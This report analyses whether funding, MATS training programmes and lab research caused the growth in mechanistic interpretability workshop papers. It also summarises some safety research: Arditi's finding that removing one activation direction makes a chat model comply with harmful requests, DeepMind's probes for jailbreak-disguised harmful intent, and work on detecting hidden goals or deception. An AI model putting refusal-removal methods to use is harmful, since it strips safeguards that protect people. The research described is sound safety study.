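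Money for training is the other large gap. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* lists a grant of $23.6 million over two years to MATS in May 2025, although the site marks the entry as having failed its source check. If the entry is right, this grant was about twice the total of the interpretability grants above. MATS also covers other parts of alignment and AI governance, so only some of the money would have gone to interpretability. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page describes another $12 million from Open Philanthropy, which FAR.AI passes on to academics and independent researchers working on AI safety.

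### Public money

Interpretability research also received money from outside AI safety. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a platform that gives US researchers access to the internal computations of very large language models. This is more than Open Philanthropy's individual interpretability grants combined.

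NSF officials mostly justified the grant by saying that people need to understand chatbots and their effects on society, and that academics struggle to run the largest models themselves. One programme director also said the project would help researchers explore what keeps language models safe and secure. But the NSF is a general science funder, so its decision is good evidence that the research questions could attract substantial money from funders other than safety philanthropies.

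David Bau leads the project, and Open Philanthropy had supported him since April 2022, which makes it harder to credit the NSF grant to the research questions alone. The earlier money may have helped him build the group and produce the results that persuaded the NSF. Or both funders may have recognised the same strong researcher, in which case the NSF would have backed him anyway.

### Whether the money led or followed

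At first, funding followed the research. The Circuits articles were already out when Olah wrote his part of Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, which aimed to get more research like them. Opinion among people worried about AI had also already begun to shift. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* reports that its author had become much more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability over the previous four years, and credits Olah with championing it during that time.

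The move to language models also came before any awards from the call. Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in December 2021, while the call was still open for proposals. The 2021 grants therefore caused neither the original idea nor its extension to language models. Anthropic's own spending may have caused the extension.

Funding could explain why there were 801 papers in 2026 instead of, say, 300, even if donors did not come up with the original idea. Donors often want to see some results before they pay for more research, so even very effective grants would often arrive after the idea.

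This reply answers one objection to the funding explanation, but it also makes the timing weaker evidence for that explanation. Grants came before the surge in submissions, as we would expect if funding caused it. But if grantmakers are good at spotting topics that are about to grow, their grants will come before the growth even when they do nothing to cause it.

Yearly grant totals also do little to show whether funding caused the surge, because workshop submissions rose and slowed in the same pattern as submissions to ICML as a whole, and safety grants cannot explain the pattern across ICML. Technical safety grants fell in 2024, and the 2025 workshop received fewer papers than steady growth would have produced. Then $40 million became available before workshop submissions jumped in 2026.

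The timing of the 2021 call also makes it harder to attribute the growth in papers after 2024 to its grants. They lasted at most two years from spring 2022, so recipients had probably spent most of the money by the first workshop's deadline in May 2024. That spending would have raised the 2024 count at least as directly as later counts. The grants could still have contributed to the later growth if students who learned the subject with this funding later supervised others.

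Whether more money would have produced more papers depends on what was in short supply. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmaking staff had held back its spending, and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, was limited by money. In *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and that the fund had put about 40% of the grants above its quality bar on hold because it was unsure of its future income. So in 2023, an extra donation would probably have done more for individuals who needed a stipend than for large research projects.

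### What grantees would otherwise have studied

Grant lists show who received money and what they planned to do with it, but not what they would have studied without it. The recipients' situations also differed a great deal.

Arthur Conmy, for example, received $52,000 in July 2023 to work with Nanda for six months. According to ARM Fund's *Arthur Conmy* page, when he applied he was already investigating a circuit in a language model and had co-written an earlier paper on the subject. He would probably have continued in some form without the grant, perhaps more slowly. Monson was moving into the field, so his grant is more likely to have changed what he worked on. But he too had chosen his topic before applying, and might have found another way to pursue it.

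Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 after they had finished the main research and written it up on LessWrong. The money let them work with outside writers to turn the posts into academic papers, and two preprints followed. A grant like this can increase the number of papers without producing much new research.

The effect of grants to professors is even harder to judge. Belinkov was helping to organise BlackboxNLP in 2019, before his 2022 grant from Open Philanthropy, so the grant did not introduce him to interpretability. It may have let him take on students he could not otherwise afford. Or it may have paid for students whom another funder would have supported, freeing that funder's money for something else. We can't tell which from the list.

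Even a grant's listed topic can be misleading. The Long-Term Future Fund lists one of Smith's grants under language-model tools to help alignment researchers, but the results Zhang describes under that grant concern sparse autoencoders. Applicants supply most of these descriptions themselves, and their research plans can change after they apply.

Finding out what happened to the applicants whose grants the fund put on hold in 2023 would be more informative than another list of recipients. They had met the fund's standard, but had to wait or look elsewhere because money was short. The grants made little difference to the number of papers if most of those who proposed interpretability projects wrote their papers anyway, but a considerable difference if most went into other work. The comparison would be imperfect because the fund held back the lowest-rated applications that met its standard,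 and it expected to pay some of them later.

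## Training programmes: participants, alternatives and papers

Grant lists cannot show what recipients would have done without funding, but MATS has asked its participants what they would have done without the programme. Their answers suggest that some would not otherwise have written their interpretability papers. But the people MATS was training around the time of the 2026 workshop probably wrote no more than about a tenth of the submissions, and they account for even less of the growth since 2024. MATS alumni, and the tools and tutorials that some of them have made, may account for more.

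### How MATS turns a newcomer into an author

MATS usually runs two cohorts a year. The winter 2023–24 cohort is the best documented, and it finished about eleven weeks before the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's deadline. Open Philanthropy and donors on Manifund helped pay for it, so MATS is one way safety philanthropy reaches the field.

That winter, 429 people applied to MATS and 63 joined as "scholars", whom MATS now calls "fellows". Mentors picked their own scholars, with acceptance rates from 2.6% to 33%. Neel Nanda asked each of his applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and send him their findings. He took 30 of them through about a month of online training, in which they read the main papers, watched him do research and worked on a problem in pairs. Ten then joined the main programme, where the pairs continued their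 projects.

Nanda's test is one reason why MATS did not necessarily cause the papers its scholars wrote. All his scholars had chosen interpretability, and had done some, before they received anything from the programme. But some unsuccessful applicants have told Nanda that they enjoyed the test so much that they decided to pursue a research career.

The main programme lasted ten weeks in Berkeley. Scholars met their mentors at least once a week, and the median scholar reported two hours of contact a week. MATS also provided housing, an office and research managers, who checked on progress and helped when a project got stuck. Halfway through, each scholar wrote a research plan, which many reused in grant applications, and at the end each gave a ten-minute talk. 52% of these talks were about interpretability, and 37% were about mechanistic interpretability.

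The main MATS programme lasts ten weeks, which is a short time to go from an idea to a finished paper, so MATS offers an extension. In 2024 the extension lasted about four months, with less supervision and few compulsory events. Scholars said they had only begun to build momentum by the end of the main programme, and many said it was during the extension that they finally produced something other researchers could read.

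Scholars also have a strong incentive to publish. At the end of the winter programme, over 60% considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most commonly named obstacle. They can easily improve that record through a workshop that accepts short papers and lets authors submit the same work to a conference later. Training programmes may therefore increase submissions both by increasing the amount of research and by bringing in people who need publications.

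### What the scholars would otherwise have done

At the start of the winter programme, MATS asked scholars what they would most likely have been doing if MATS did not exist. Of those who answered, 24% said they would have done alignment research on their own without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. Another 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said they would have taken classes.

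If each scholar gave one answer, 37% said they would have been doing alignment research anyway. (The instructions were to pick one category, but according to MATS's summary of the results, scholars could pick several.) They might not have written the same papers, though, because people working alone might have taken longer, given up, or studied something other than interpretability. One scholar expected to do similar research with less mentorship, which suggests a later or weaker paper more than no paper.

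About a third of the cohort, or roughly 21 people, would otherwise have had an industry job or taken classes. They are the clearest cases of researchers the programme added to the field. If half of them worked on interpretability at MATS, the programme brought ten or eleven of them into the subject that winter.

Some mentors also described effects they thought MATS had caused. One said a project on benchmarking interpretability methods would not have happened without the programme. Another thought two fewer people would have done this kind of fellowship, though not necessarily the same two, since at least one had an offer from a different mentor.

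Mentoring also takes time from other research. For 74% of the mentors who answered, it competed with their projects outside MATS. Some papers by scholars will therefore have replaced papers that their mentors would have written. A count of MATS papers leaves out this loss, though it is probably smaller than the gain, because a few hours of a mentor's week can support a scholar's full-time work.

MATS surveyed alumni about the lowest stipend they would have accepted, and 35% said they would have come unpaid. The average minimum across all respondents was $2,160 a month. Scholars in the summer of 2023 had received $40 an hour. After the survey, MATS and AI Safety Support, the charity that paid the stipends, cut this to $30, or $4,800 a month. The answers probably understate what applicants need, because alumni already knew how useful the programme had been to them, and the survey didn't reach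 people who had stayed away because of the pay.

The 35% of papers cannot be counted as needing no funding, because even an unpaid scholar would have had a mentor, an office, housing and food, and donors pay for most of that. The survey suggests that raising stipends attracts few additional people, while adding places attracts more. The pay cut allowed MATS to take about 18 more scholars. Mentors wanted still more, and MATS thought the best of the rejected applicants were generally talented, but it did not have the money. More funding would therefore have meant more scholars that winter.

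MATS also surveyed its alumni around 2024, and 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure includes people who were only willing to say "possibly", and people who have just spent months on a programme may overestimate how much it helped them. In the same survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Speeding up a paper can move it to an earlier edition of the workshop without increasing the total across editions.

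### The extension phase and its publications

Fifty scholars applied for the extension that followed the winter programme, and 36 took part between April and July 2024. MATS chose them based on their mentors' recommendations, their research plans and whether they had their own funding, which generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund had approved 30 of the 42 scholars who applied to it.

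The MATS figures therefore overlap with the grant records. A scholar who wrote a paper during the extension may have had both a MATS mentor and a Long-Term Future Fund grant, so adding the papers from each source could count that paper twice.

The workshop's deadline of 29 May 2024 fell in the middle of the extension. MATS described this deadline and the NeurIPS deadline a week earlier as important milestones that shaped how scholars approached their projects. This is fairly direct evidence that some scholars were aiming for this workshop in particular. MATS did not report how many of them submitted a paper.

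According to MATS, around 75% of the extension scholars published their results in some form, such as a conference paper, preprint, blog post or code. MATS reported the share with a peer-reviewed paper inconsistently, as 57% of those who published (about 43% of the cohort) in one passage and 57% of the whole cohort in another. Only 18 scholars took part in the follow-up, so the two readings differ by two or three people.

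A later dataset covers more people. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of MATS's 2026 review of how it selects fellows, counts alumni with at least one publication. The table separates alumni who stopped after the main programme from those who went on to an extension.

| Cohort | Main programme only | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
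| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| Winter 2026 | 12 of 87 (14%) | – |

In all four cohorts with an extension, the scholars who stayed on were more likely to publish. Extra time and money probably helped, but MATS had also picked these scholars partly because their projects looked promising. The figure for winter 2026 is low mainly because those fellows had finished only weeks before MATS ran the analysis in May. The figures cover every subject MATS supports and don't separate out interpretability.

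MATS also surveyed alumni in 2025, and respondents from both stages of the winter 2023–24 cohort reported a publication rate of 100%. Only ten people from that cohort responded, and MATS warns that respondents tend to be more successful and engaged, so the publication dataset is a better guide to how often MATS scholars publish.

### How many workshop papers this could be

A simple calculation illustrates the scale. It assumes that 52% of scholars worked on interpretability, as the talks suggest, and that each of them submitted exactly one paper to the workshop, so it is not an estimate.

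On these assumptions, the 36 extension scholars would have submitted about 19 papers in 2024, or 13% of the 143 submissions. Counting all 63 scholars from the winter programme gives about 33 papers, or 23%. If only the 37% whose talks were on mechanistic interpretability had submitted, the shares would be 9% and 16%.

The workshop's 2026 deadline was 8 May, so the relevant main MATS cohort is the one that ran from January to March. The publication dataset lists 87 people in that cohort. Another 75 had most recently been in the extension that followed the summer 2025 programme, and many of them could have had papers ready. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest programme yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, but that cohort started in June, after the deadline.

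| Scholars included | Number | Papers, if 52% submit one each | Share of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, extension only | 36 | 19 | 13% |
| 2024, whole winter cohort | 63 | 33 | 23% |
| 2026, winter cohort | 87 | 45 | 6% |
| 2026, winter cohort and earlier extension | 162 | 84 | 11% |

MATS grew over these two years, but the workshop grew much faster. Between the two winter cohorts, the number of papers rose from 33 to 45. The additional 12 papers are about 2% of the workshop's total rise of 658. The assumption about topics hardly affects this conclusion, since even if each of the 162 people in the bottom row had submitted an interpretability paper, they would have supplied only 20% of the submissions in 2026.

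One paper per scholar is probably an overestimate. Nanda's scholars write their papers in pairs, and other MATS scholars often share a project. If every paper had two scholars among its authors, all the shares in the table would halve. But some scholars write more than one paper.

The calculation also attributes every paper by MATS scholars to the programme. If the 37% who expected to do alignment research anyway would have submitted the same papers, only about 21 of the 33 papers in 2024, or 14% of submissions, were due to MATS. MATS may therefore have noticeably increased the size of the first workshop but had little direct effect on the workshop's later growth.

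MATS's publication totals also suggest that it accounts for a small share of the workshop's submissions. MATS reports more than 215 research publications over the past four years, an average of about 54 a year on all subjects. If it produced twice that many in the year before the 2026 deadline, and half were on interpretability, that would be 54 papers, or 7% of the workshop's submissions. MATS's total leaves out rejected papers and possibly much of what alumni wrote later, so the number of submissions from MATS could be higher.

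### Alumni, trainees and tools

Counting only current scholars leaves out most of the people MATS has trained. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the first full cohort. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* reports 527 alumni by the spring of 2026. If 52% of them had each submitted one paper to the 2026 workshop, they would have supplied about 274 papers, or 34% of submissions. If a fifth had, the share would be 13%.

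Neither share was measured, but the difference between them shows that the effect of MATS depends mainly on what its alumni do. The number of alumni also kept growing between editions of the workshop, while individual cohorts grew only modestly. A calculation based on the 2026 cohort would miss a doctoral student who attended MATS in 2023 and submitted a paper in 2026. Some alumni would have become interpretability researchers without MATS, and the longer ago they attended, the harder it is to tell what the programme changed.

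Alumni also teach, and they can bring newcomers into the field who have had no contact with MATS. Seven of Nanda's former scholars do interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two lead research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A participant in the 2024 extension co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, and anyone who uses those tools in a workshop paper has benefited indirectly from the programme.

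By his own count, Nanda mentored about 50 junior researchers in the three years to August 2025 and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, 15 of them at top conferences. Ten papers a year, roughly his average, would be 7% of the submissions to the 2024 workshop, a lot for one person, but only about 1% of those in 2026.

The 33 scholars in his four most recent cohorts included nine who were doing or had recently finished a machine-learning doctorate, three master's students in machine learning and seven undergraduates. Five had been software engineers and two had been traders. A student already doing a doctorate in machine learning may well have found interpretability without help, but a trader would have been less likely to. Five of the eight scholars in his summer 2025 cohort had little previous experience in mechanistic interpretability.

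Nanda also helps people who don't reach the main programme. In that same cohort, he helped eight to ten people who had done only his online training to write papers based on their projects there. They roughly double the number of people writing papers with his help, but a count of his full scholars would not include them. Donors help fund this too, since people in the online phase now receive a stipend.

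### What the papers themselves can show

The most direct check on the funding explanation would be to record the authors' employers, training programmes and acknowledged grants for each edition's prize-winning and spotlight papers. Nobody seems to have published such a tally. Even a complete one could miss some support, because acknowledgements often leave out free housing or a tutorial that taught the first author the subject. Prize-winning papers are also a poor sample of the surge, much of which consisted of ordinary submissions by new authors.

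MATS's *Summer 2024*, which lists its scholars' work from between the first two editions, includes at least five papers on interpretability, three of them about sparse autoencoders. Ten MATS scholars co-wrote these papers, which is another reason to think that an estimate of one paper per scholar is too high. The list does not record which workshops the papers went to.

One of the five, by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Nanda, improved a common type of sparse autoencoder. The standard version uses a fixed number of features to describe a language model's activations at each token. Their version fixes only the average number across a batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can use more features and simple ones fewer. It reconstructed the activations of two language models more accurately with the same average number of features. A pair of scholars can finish a project like this in a few months,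 but only when a recent method has obvious room for improvement, so the paper fits both main explanations.

Andy Arditi's research on refusal had more influence on other researchers. Working with Nanda through MATS, Arditi and colleagues compared a chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and found that they differed in one consistent direction. When they removed that direction, the model complied with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Projects at several AI companies followed, including one at Meta that tried to fix the weakness. If MATS deserves credit for this research, it also deserves some credit for papers others wrote in response.

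Arditi later helped to run the workshop, too. In *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) describe themselves as its programme chairs and thank Nanda and David Bau, both recipients of safety grants, for discussing the work. So people with safety funding helped to create the venue as well as papers submitted to it. Without the workshop, some of the 801 papers would have gone elsewhere and others might never have been submitted anywhere.

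### ARENA, SPAR and similar programmes

MATS is one of many training programmes. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit by an evaluation specialist, covers 17, including AI Safety Camp, LASR Labs, Anthropic's fellowship and Apart Research. The programmes differ greatly in length, cost and subject.

SPAR matches part-time participants with mentors who supervise them remotely, and does not pay a stipend. It accepted about 300 people for one recent round, around three times as many as MATS. If a fifth of them worked on interpretability in teams of three that each wrote one paper (these numbers are invented), they would produce 20 papers, compared with 45 in the illustration for MATS's winter 2026 cohort. But SPAR costs much less per person, so it might add more papers per dollar donors spend.

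ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) mainly teaches technical skills. It may affect submissions largely through its free online exercises. Nanda includes ARENA's tutorials in a collection of files that he recommends loading into a chatbot while working on an interpretability problem. Someone could learn the subject this way without having a mentor or appearing in any programme's figures, and would also count as an example of AI assistance.

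Adding up the participants of all these programmes would overstate how many people they trained. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found that over 10% of fellows later did another. The overlap could be greater among people who stay in research, since many of them use a shorter programme to prepare for MATS.

### When MATS tried to do less interpretability

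If MATS had been driving the surge, cutting its interpretability training should have slowed the growth in submissions, perhaps after a delay. MATS planned such a cut in 2024.

Before that, interpretability had been taking up more of the programme. According to *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, one fifth of that summer's final projects involved mechanistic interpretability. The share of talks on it had reached 37% by the following winter. MATS thought this was too high. For the summer of 2024 it planned to reduce all interpretability research from 44% of scholars' work to 35%, and to increase research on supervising and controlling AI systems from 17% to 27%. (The 44% is lower than the 52% of talks because MATS measured it differently.)

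The list of mentors suggests that the share fell. One mentor counted 11 of 39 people (28%) working on mechanistic interpretability that summer, compared with about 8 of 23 (35%) the previous winter.

But the number of interpretability scholars probably rose, because the whole programme grew from 63 scholars to about 90. If MATS met its target, about 32 scholars worked on interpretability that summer, compared with about 28 in the winter. Workshop submissions more than doubled between the 2024 and 2025 editions, while the estimated number of interpretability scholars rose by about 14%.

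This is moderately strong evidence that MATS's current scholars were not responsible for the growth. It is much weaker evidence against training as a cause in general, because the number of alumni kept rising throughout and people whom MATS turned away could join other programmes. It also does not cover the largest jump in submissions, between 2025 and 2026. MATS now groups interpretability with other experimental research in a broad "Empirical" track, so track sizes do not show whether interpretability's share has continued to fall.

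MATS can decide how much interpretability research it supports. According to *MATS mentor selection*, expert advisers rated potential mentors, and MATS generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10. It accepted some with lower scores to get a wider range of research. The advisers also influenced how many scholars each mentor could have. So the topics scholars worked on partly reflected what MATS and its advisers thought would reduce the risks from AI.

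Applicants' own interests also mattered. When MATS announced its plan to cut back, interpretability was still the most popular subject among both applicants and potential mentors, so people were not studying it only because MATS offered places. However, many had presumably become interested through the safety community, so they might not have come to the subject without any safety-funded influence.

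The number of applicants has also grown faster than the number of places. MATS received 429 applications for winter 2023–24. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,184 for the following summer, 1,296 for winter 2026 and 2,210 for summer 2026. By 2026 far more people wanted to do this kind of research than MATS could train, and some of them may have submitted papers without its help.

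### Comparing scholars with rejected applicants

The best available way to estimate what MATS scholars would have done without the programme would be to compare them with applicants it narrowly rejected. Those applicants wanted to do the same research at the same time and had nearly the same qualifications, so the difference between the two groups' paper counts would show roughly how many papers the programme added.

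No such comparison seems to exist. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants. ML4Good, which runs short training courses and was not in the audit, published an assessment of its own impact shortly afterwards and plans to include a comparison group for its next cohort. MATS staff have said that Coefficient Giving studied the programme's impact in detail, but Coefficient Giving has not released the results.

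MATS already has much of the information it would need. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, mentors put 189 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 on their final lists. MATS offered places to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list. MATS (2026) followed the careers and publications of its alumni in the same review, but not those of applicants it had turned down. Someone could look up the published papers of both groups of finalists in a year or two without changing how MATS selects anyone.

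The comparison would work best if luck played a large part in who got a place, and there is some evidence that it does. Applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of participants, depending on the cohort. Applicants who scored higher on a programming test were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, higher scorers were no more likely to impress their mentors. So the people just above and just below the cutoff may be quite similar.

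One cohort might still be too small. Suppose 60% of the 126 people with offers published an interpretability paper, compared with 45% of the 63 on the waiting list. That difference of 15 percentage points would barely be statistically significant by the usual standard. The real publication rates for interpretability would be lower because many applicants work on other subjects, so combining several cohorts would make sense.

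Some rejected applicants later get into MATS. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Other rejected applicants will have joined SPAR or another fellowship. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would then measure the benefit of MATS over the next best programme, and could show a small difference even if training programmes as a whole had a large effect on the number of papers.

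Some people who run training programmes object that the best few participants account for most of the benefit, and that no rejected applicant is comparable to them. This is a reasonable objection to using narrowly rejected applicants to judge how much MATS reduces the risks from AI. It matters less for explaining the surge, because an influential paper and a forgettable one each add one to the workshop's total.

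Assigning places by lottery among well-qualified applicants would produce stronger evidence. MATS staff have argued against this because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with. The staff also worry that powerful AI could arrive within a few years, which would make even one weaker cohort a serious loss. Looking up what earlier rejected applicants have published would raise neither problem.

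## Laboratory research and the work that followed it

AI companies influence many more researchers than they employ or mentor, because anyone can build on the methods and tools they publish. Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders is a good case to study because many outsiders took up the method within a year. But other people were already developing the same method, and workshop submissions kept rising after Google DeepMind's team lost confidence in the method.

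### What the companies gave to outsiders

The companies' own staff can have written only a small share of the papers in the surge. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) lists 24 authors, all at Anthropic. Eight people signed the 2025 post in which DeepMind's team deprioritised sparse autoencoders. If each of these 32 people had submitted a paper to the 2026 workshop, they would have supplied 4% of the submissions. Author lists are a rough guide to team size, and the teams may have grown since, but most of any effect the laboratories had must have come through outsiders.

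The companies helped some researchers directly. OpenAI gave free model credits to Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) for *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and five members of its interpretability team discussed the experiments with them. Staff at Anthropic and DeepMind also supervise MATS scholars. Ivan Arcuschin, a scholar supervised by DeepMind staff, later co-chaired the 2026 workshop.

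Published methods probably reached more people. In 2023, OpenAI researchers described a way to label the parts of a model automatically. A large language model is given passages that activate a neuron and generates a description of what the neuron responds to. A model then uses only that description to predict the neuron's activity on new text, and accurate predictions suggest a good description. Anthropic and Cunningham's team both used this method that year to check their own results.

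Ready-made sparse autoencoders saved researchers outside the laboratories the large expense of training their own. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder for a single layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 features per neuron, would have about 20 billion parameters, so few students could train one. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of trained sparse autoencoders for its openly available Gemma 2 models. Outside researchers could then use them to study features in a fairly capable model.

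Some of the laboratories' apparent influence began with philanthropic grants to researchers who later worked at or with the companies. Arthur Conmy had a Long-Term Future Fund grant in July 2023. By January 2025 he was at Google DeepMind, and that month he and other company researchers co-wrote the field's list of open problems with Sharkey and colleagues. Two other grantees of the fund, Hoagy Cunningham and Monte MacDiarmid, had by 2025 co-written a paper with Anthropic's researchers on finding hidden goals in models.

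### Anthropic's paper of October 2023

Bricken and colleagues studied neurons that respond to several unrelated things, a problem Olah had raised in the 2021 call for proposals. In the small language model they used, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They attributed this to superposition, in which a model represents each feature with its own combination of neurons and so can hold more features than it has neurons.

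The model had one layer of 512 neurons. At each token, those neurons have 512 activation values, which together form a vector $x$. A sparse autoencoder learns to approximate that vector as a sum of features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction, meaning a pattern across the 512 neurons, $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the $f_i$, none of which can be negative. The penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, so the autoencoder represents each token with a few features. Anthropic's main autoencoder had 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons, and the researchers trained it on 8 billion of these activation vectors.

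They then checked what individual features did. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those that activated it most strongly. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron behaved like this feature, but a very similar one appeared when they repeated the procedure on a second model trained from a different random starting point.

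Because those examples were hand-picked, one of the authors also scored a broader sample without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median neuron scored 0, which meant he could not even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The features also captured much of what the layer did. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides when the autoencoder's approximation replaced the real activations.

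The paper acknowledged that it had no satisfactory measure of whether an autoencoder had found the right features, and that the model it studied was far smaller than the models people used.

They also put every feature online for readers to browse and included an appendix of training advice. Neel Nanda, then an outside researcher they had invited to comment, repeated the main result on another small model and released two trained autoencoders, a tutorial and some rough code. With these resources, a newcomer could start a project almost at once.

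### A year of follow-up papers

Bricken and colleagues ended their paper with a list of open problems, and other researchers soon published on most of them. One problem was whether the method would work on attention layers, and Kissane and colleagues applied it to them in 2024. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) addressed another, how to tell good features from bad ones. Chanin and colleagues found a new fault, which they called absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates in its place.

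Other researchers looked for practical uses for sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) mentions three attempts from 2024. Marks and colleagues traced circuits of features and used them to remove bias from a classifier. Smith and Brinkmann looked for undesirable features in a model that had learned human preferences. Karvonen and colleagues stopped a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

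Meanwhile, the companies worked on problems that were expensive to study. By May 2024, Anthropic had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found over 30 million features. It also released a version of Claude with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified so much that the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. DeepMind and OpenAI improved the training. The original penalty makes feature values sparse but also too small, and their researchers found several ways to avoid this, such as keeping a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

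By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had surveyed 138 studies. It covers one method in one area of application, and it includes work on retrieval, transliteration and speech that has little obvious connection with catastrophic risk.

This burst of papers is fairly good evidence of laboratory influence. It came soon after a striking demonstration, many of them addressed problems Anthropic had listed, and outsiders used autoencoders and models that companies had released. For the same reasons, it is less clear that the influence depended on money. Researchers would also have rushed to use the method if an unfunded student had invented it, as long as it answered a question they already had.

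Researchers had known for years that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things, and some had tried sparse autoencoders as a remedy before Anthropic published its paper. By 2018, academics in language processing had used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable structure in representations of words and sentences. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge applied the method to a one-layer transformer in 2022. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic credited the three with concentrating on the sparse autoencoder while Anthropic was still trying several approaches. Cunningham and colleagues published their paper, on a six-layer model, a few weeks before Anthropic's.

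If Anthropic had never published its October paper, people would therefore still have learned of the method that autumn. The burst would probably have been smaller or slower, since Cunningham's team had less evidence and no company to publicise it. But the team's work was not independent of Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues say an earlier Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), motivated that work by suggesting this general approach.

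This work also depended partly on safety philanthropy. In their acknowledgements, Cunningham and colleagues thank the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and MATS for supporting three of the authors. Without any safety money, both 2023 papers might never have been written, and the academics who had used the method on word representations might have been the next to try it on a language model. Nobody can say how long that would have taken. The earlier academic work had not led to a similar surge of papers, perhaps because the models of 2018 were less interesting to study, or because nobody had spent enough to produce such a persuasive demonstration.

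### Amodei's call for more researchers

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for more interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He worried that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before anyone could reliably check whether they were inclined to deceive people. He wanted interpretability to become something like a medical scan that developers would run on a model before releasing it.

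His requests to researchers were the most relevant to the workshop. He asked people in companies, universities and non-profit organisations to work on interpretability directly, and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He told academics and independent researchers that they could do much of the work without huge computing budgets, and suggested that neuroscientists in particular consider switching fields. He wrote that Anthropic was hiring and was investing in interpretability start-ups. It aimed for interpretability to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027.

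He asked less of governments. He thought it was too early to require companies to scan their models, but he wanted laws requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability. He also supported controls on exporting chips to China, partly because a lead over China would allow more time for interpretability to catch up.

The appeal may have brought people into the field, but the submission figures are not enough to show this. The 2025 workshop deadline was four months later, which left little time to change fields and write a paper. Newcomers had had enough time by May 2026, but by then new models, new grants and better coding tools could also have increased submissions.

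In a footnote to the essay, Amodei wrote that he had heard ICML had rejected a popular mechanistic interpretability workshop on grounds he thought were a pretext, and he took this as a sign of academic resistance to the field. If what he heard was true, the rejection would help explain why the workshop's second edition was held at NeurIPS rather than ICML 2025. It would also mean that interest in the field had grown in 2025 without the help of ICML's organisers.

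### DeepMind's change of direction

Nanda's team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving lower priority to fundamental research on the method.

The researchers had tested whether the method could do something useful that simpler methods could not. The task was to detect when a user intended harm, even if the request was disguised with a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts only looked dangerous, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a harmful instruction.

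The simpler method, a linear probe, learns a weighted sum of the model's raw activations. The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected sparse autoencoders to do better on those prompts, because a detector using a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Extra training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

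In a further experiment, the researchers trained linear probes on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations instead of the activations themselves. These probes also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information they needed. The model may also lack a single concept of harmful intent, in which case the autoencoder might have been working as intended.

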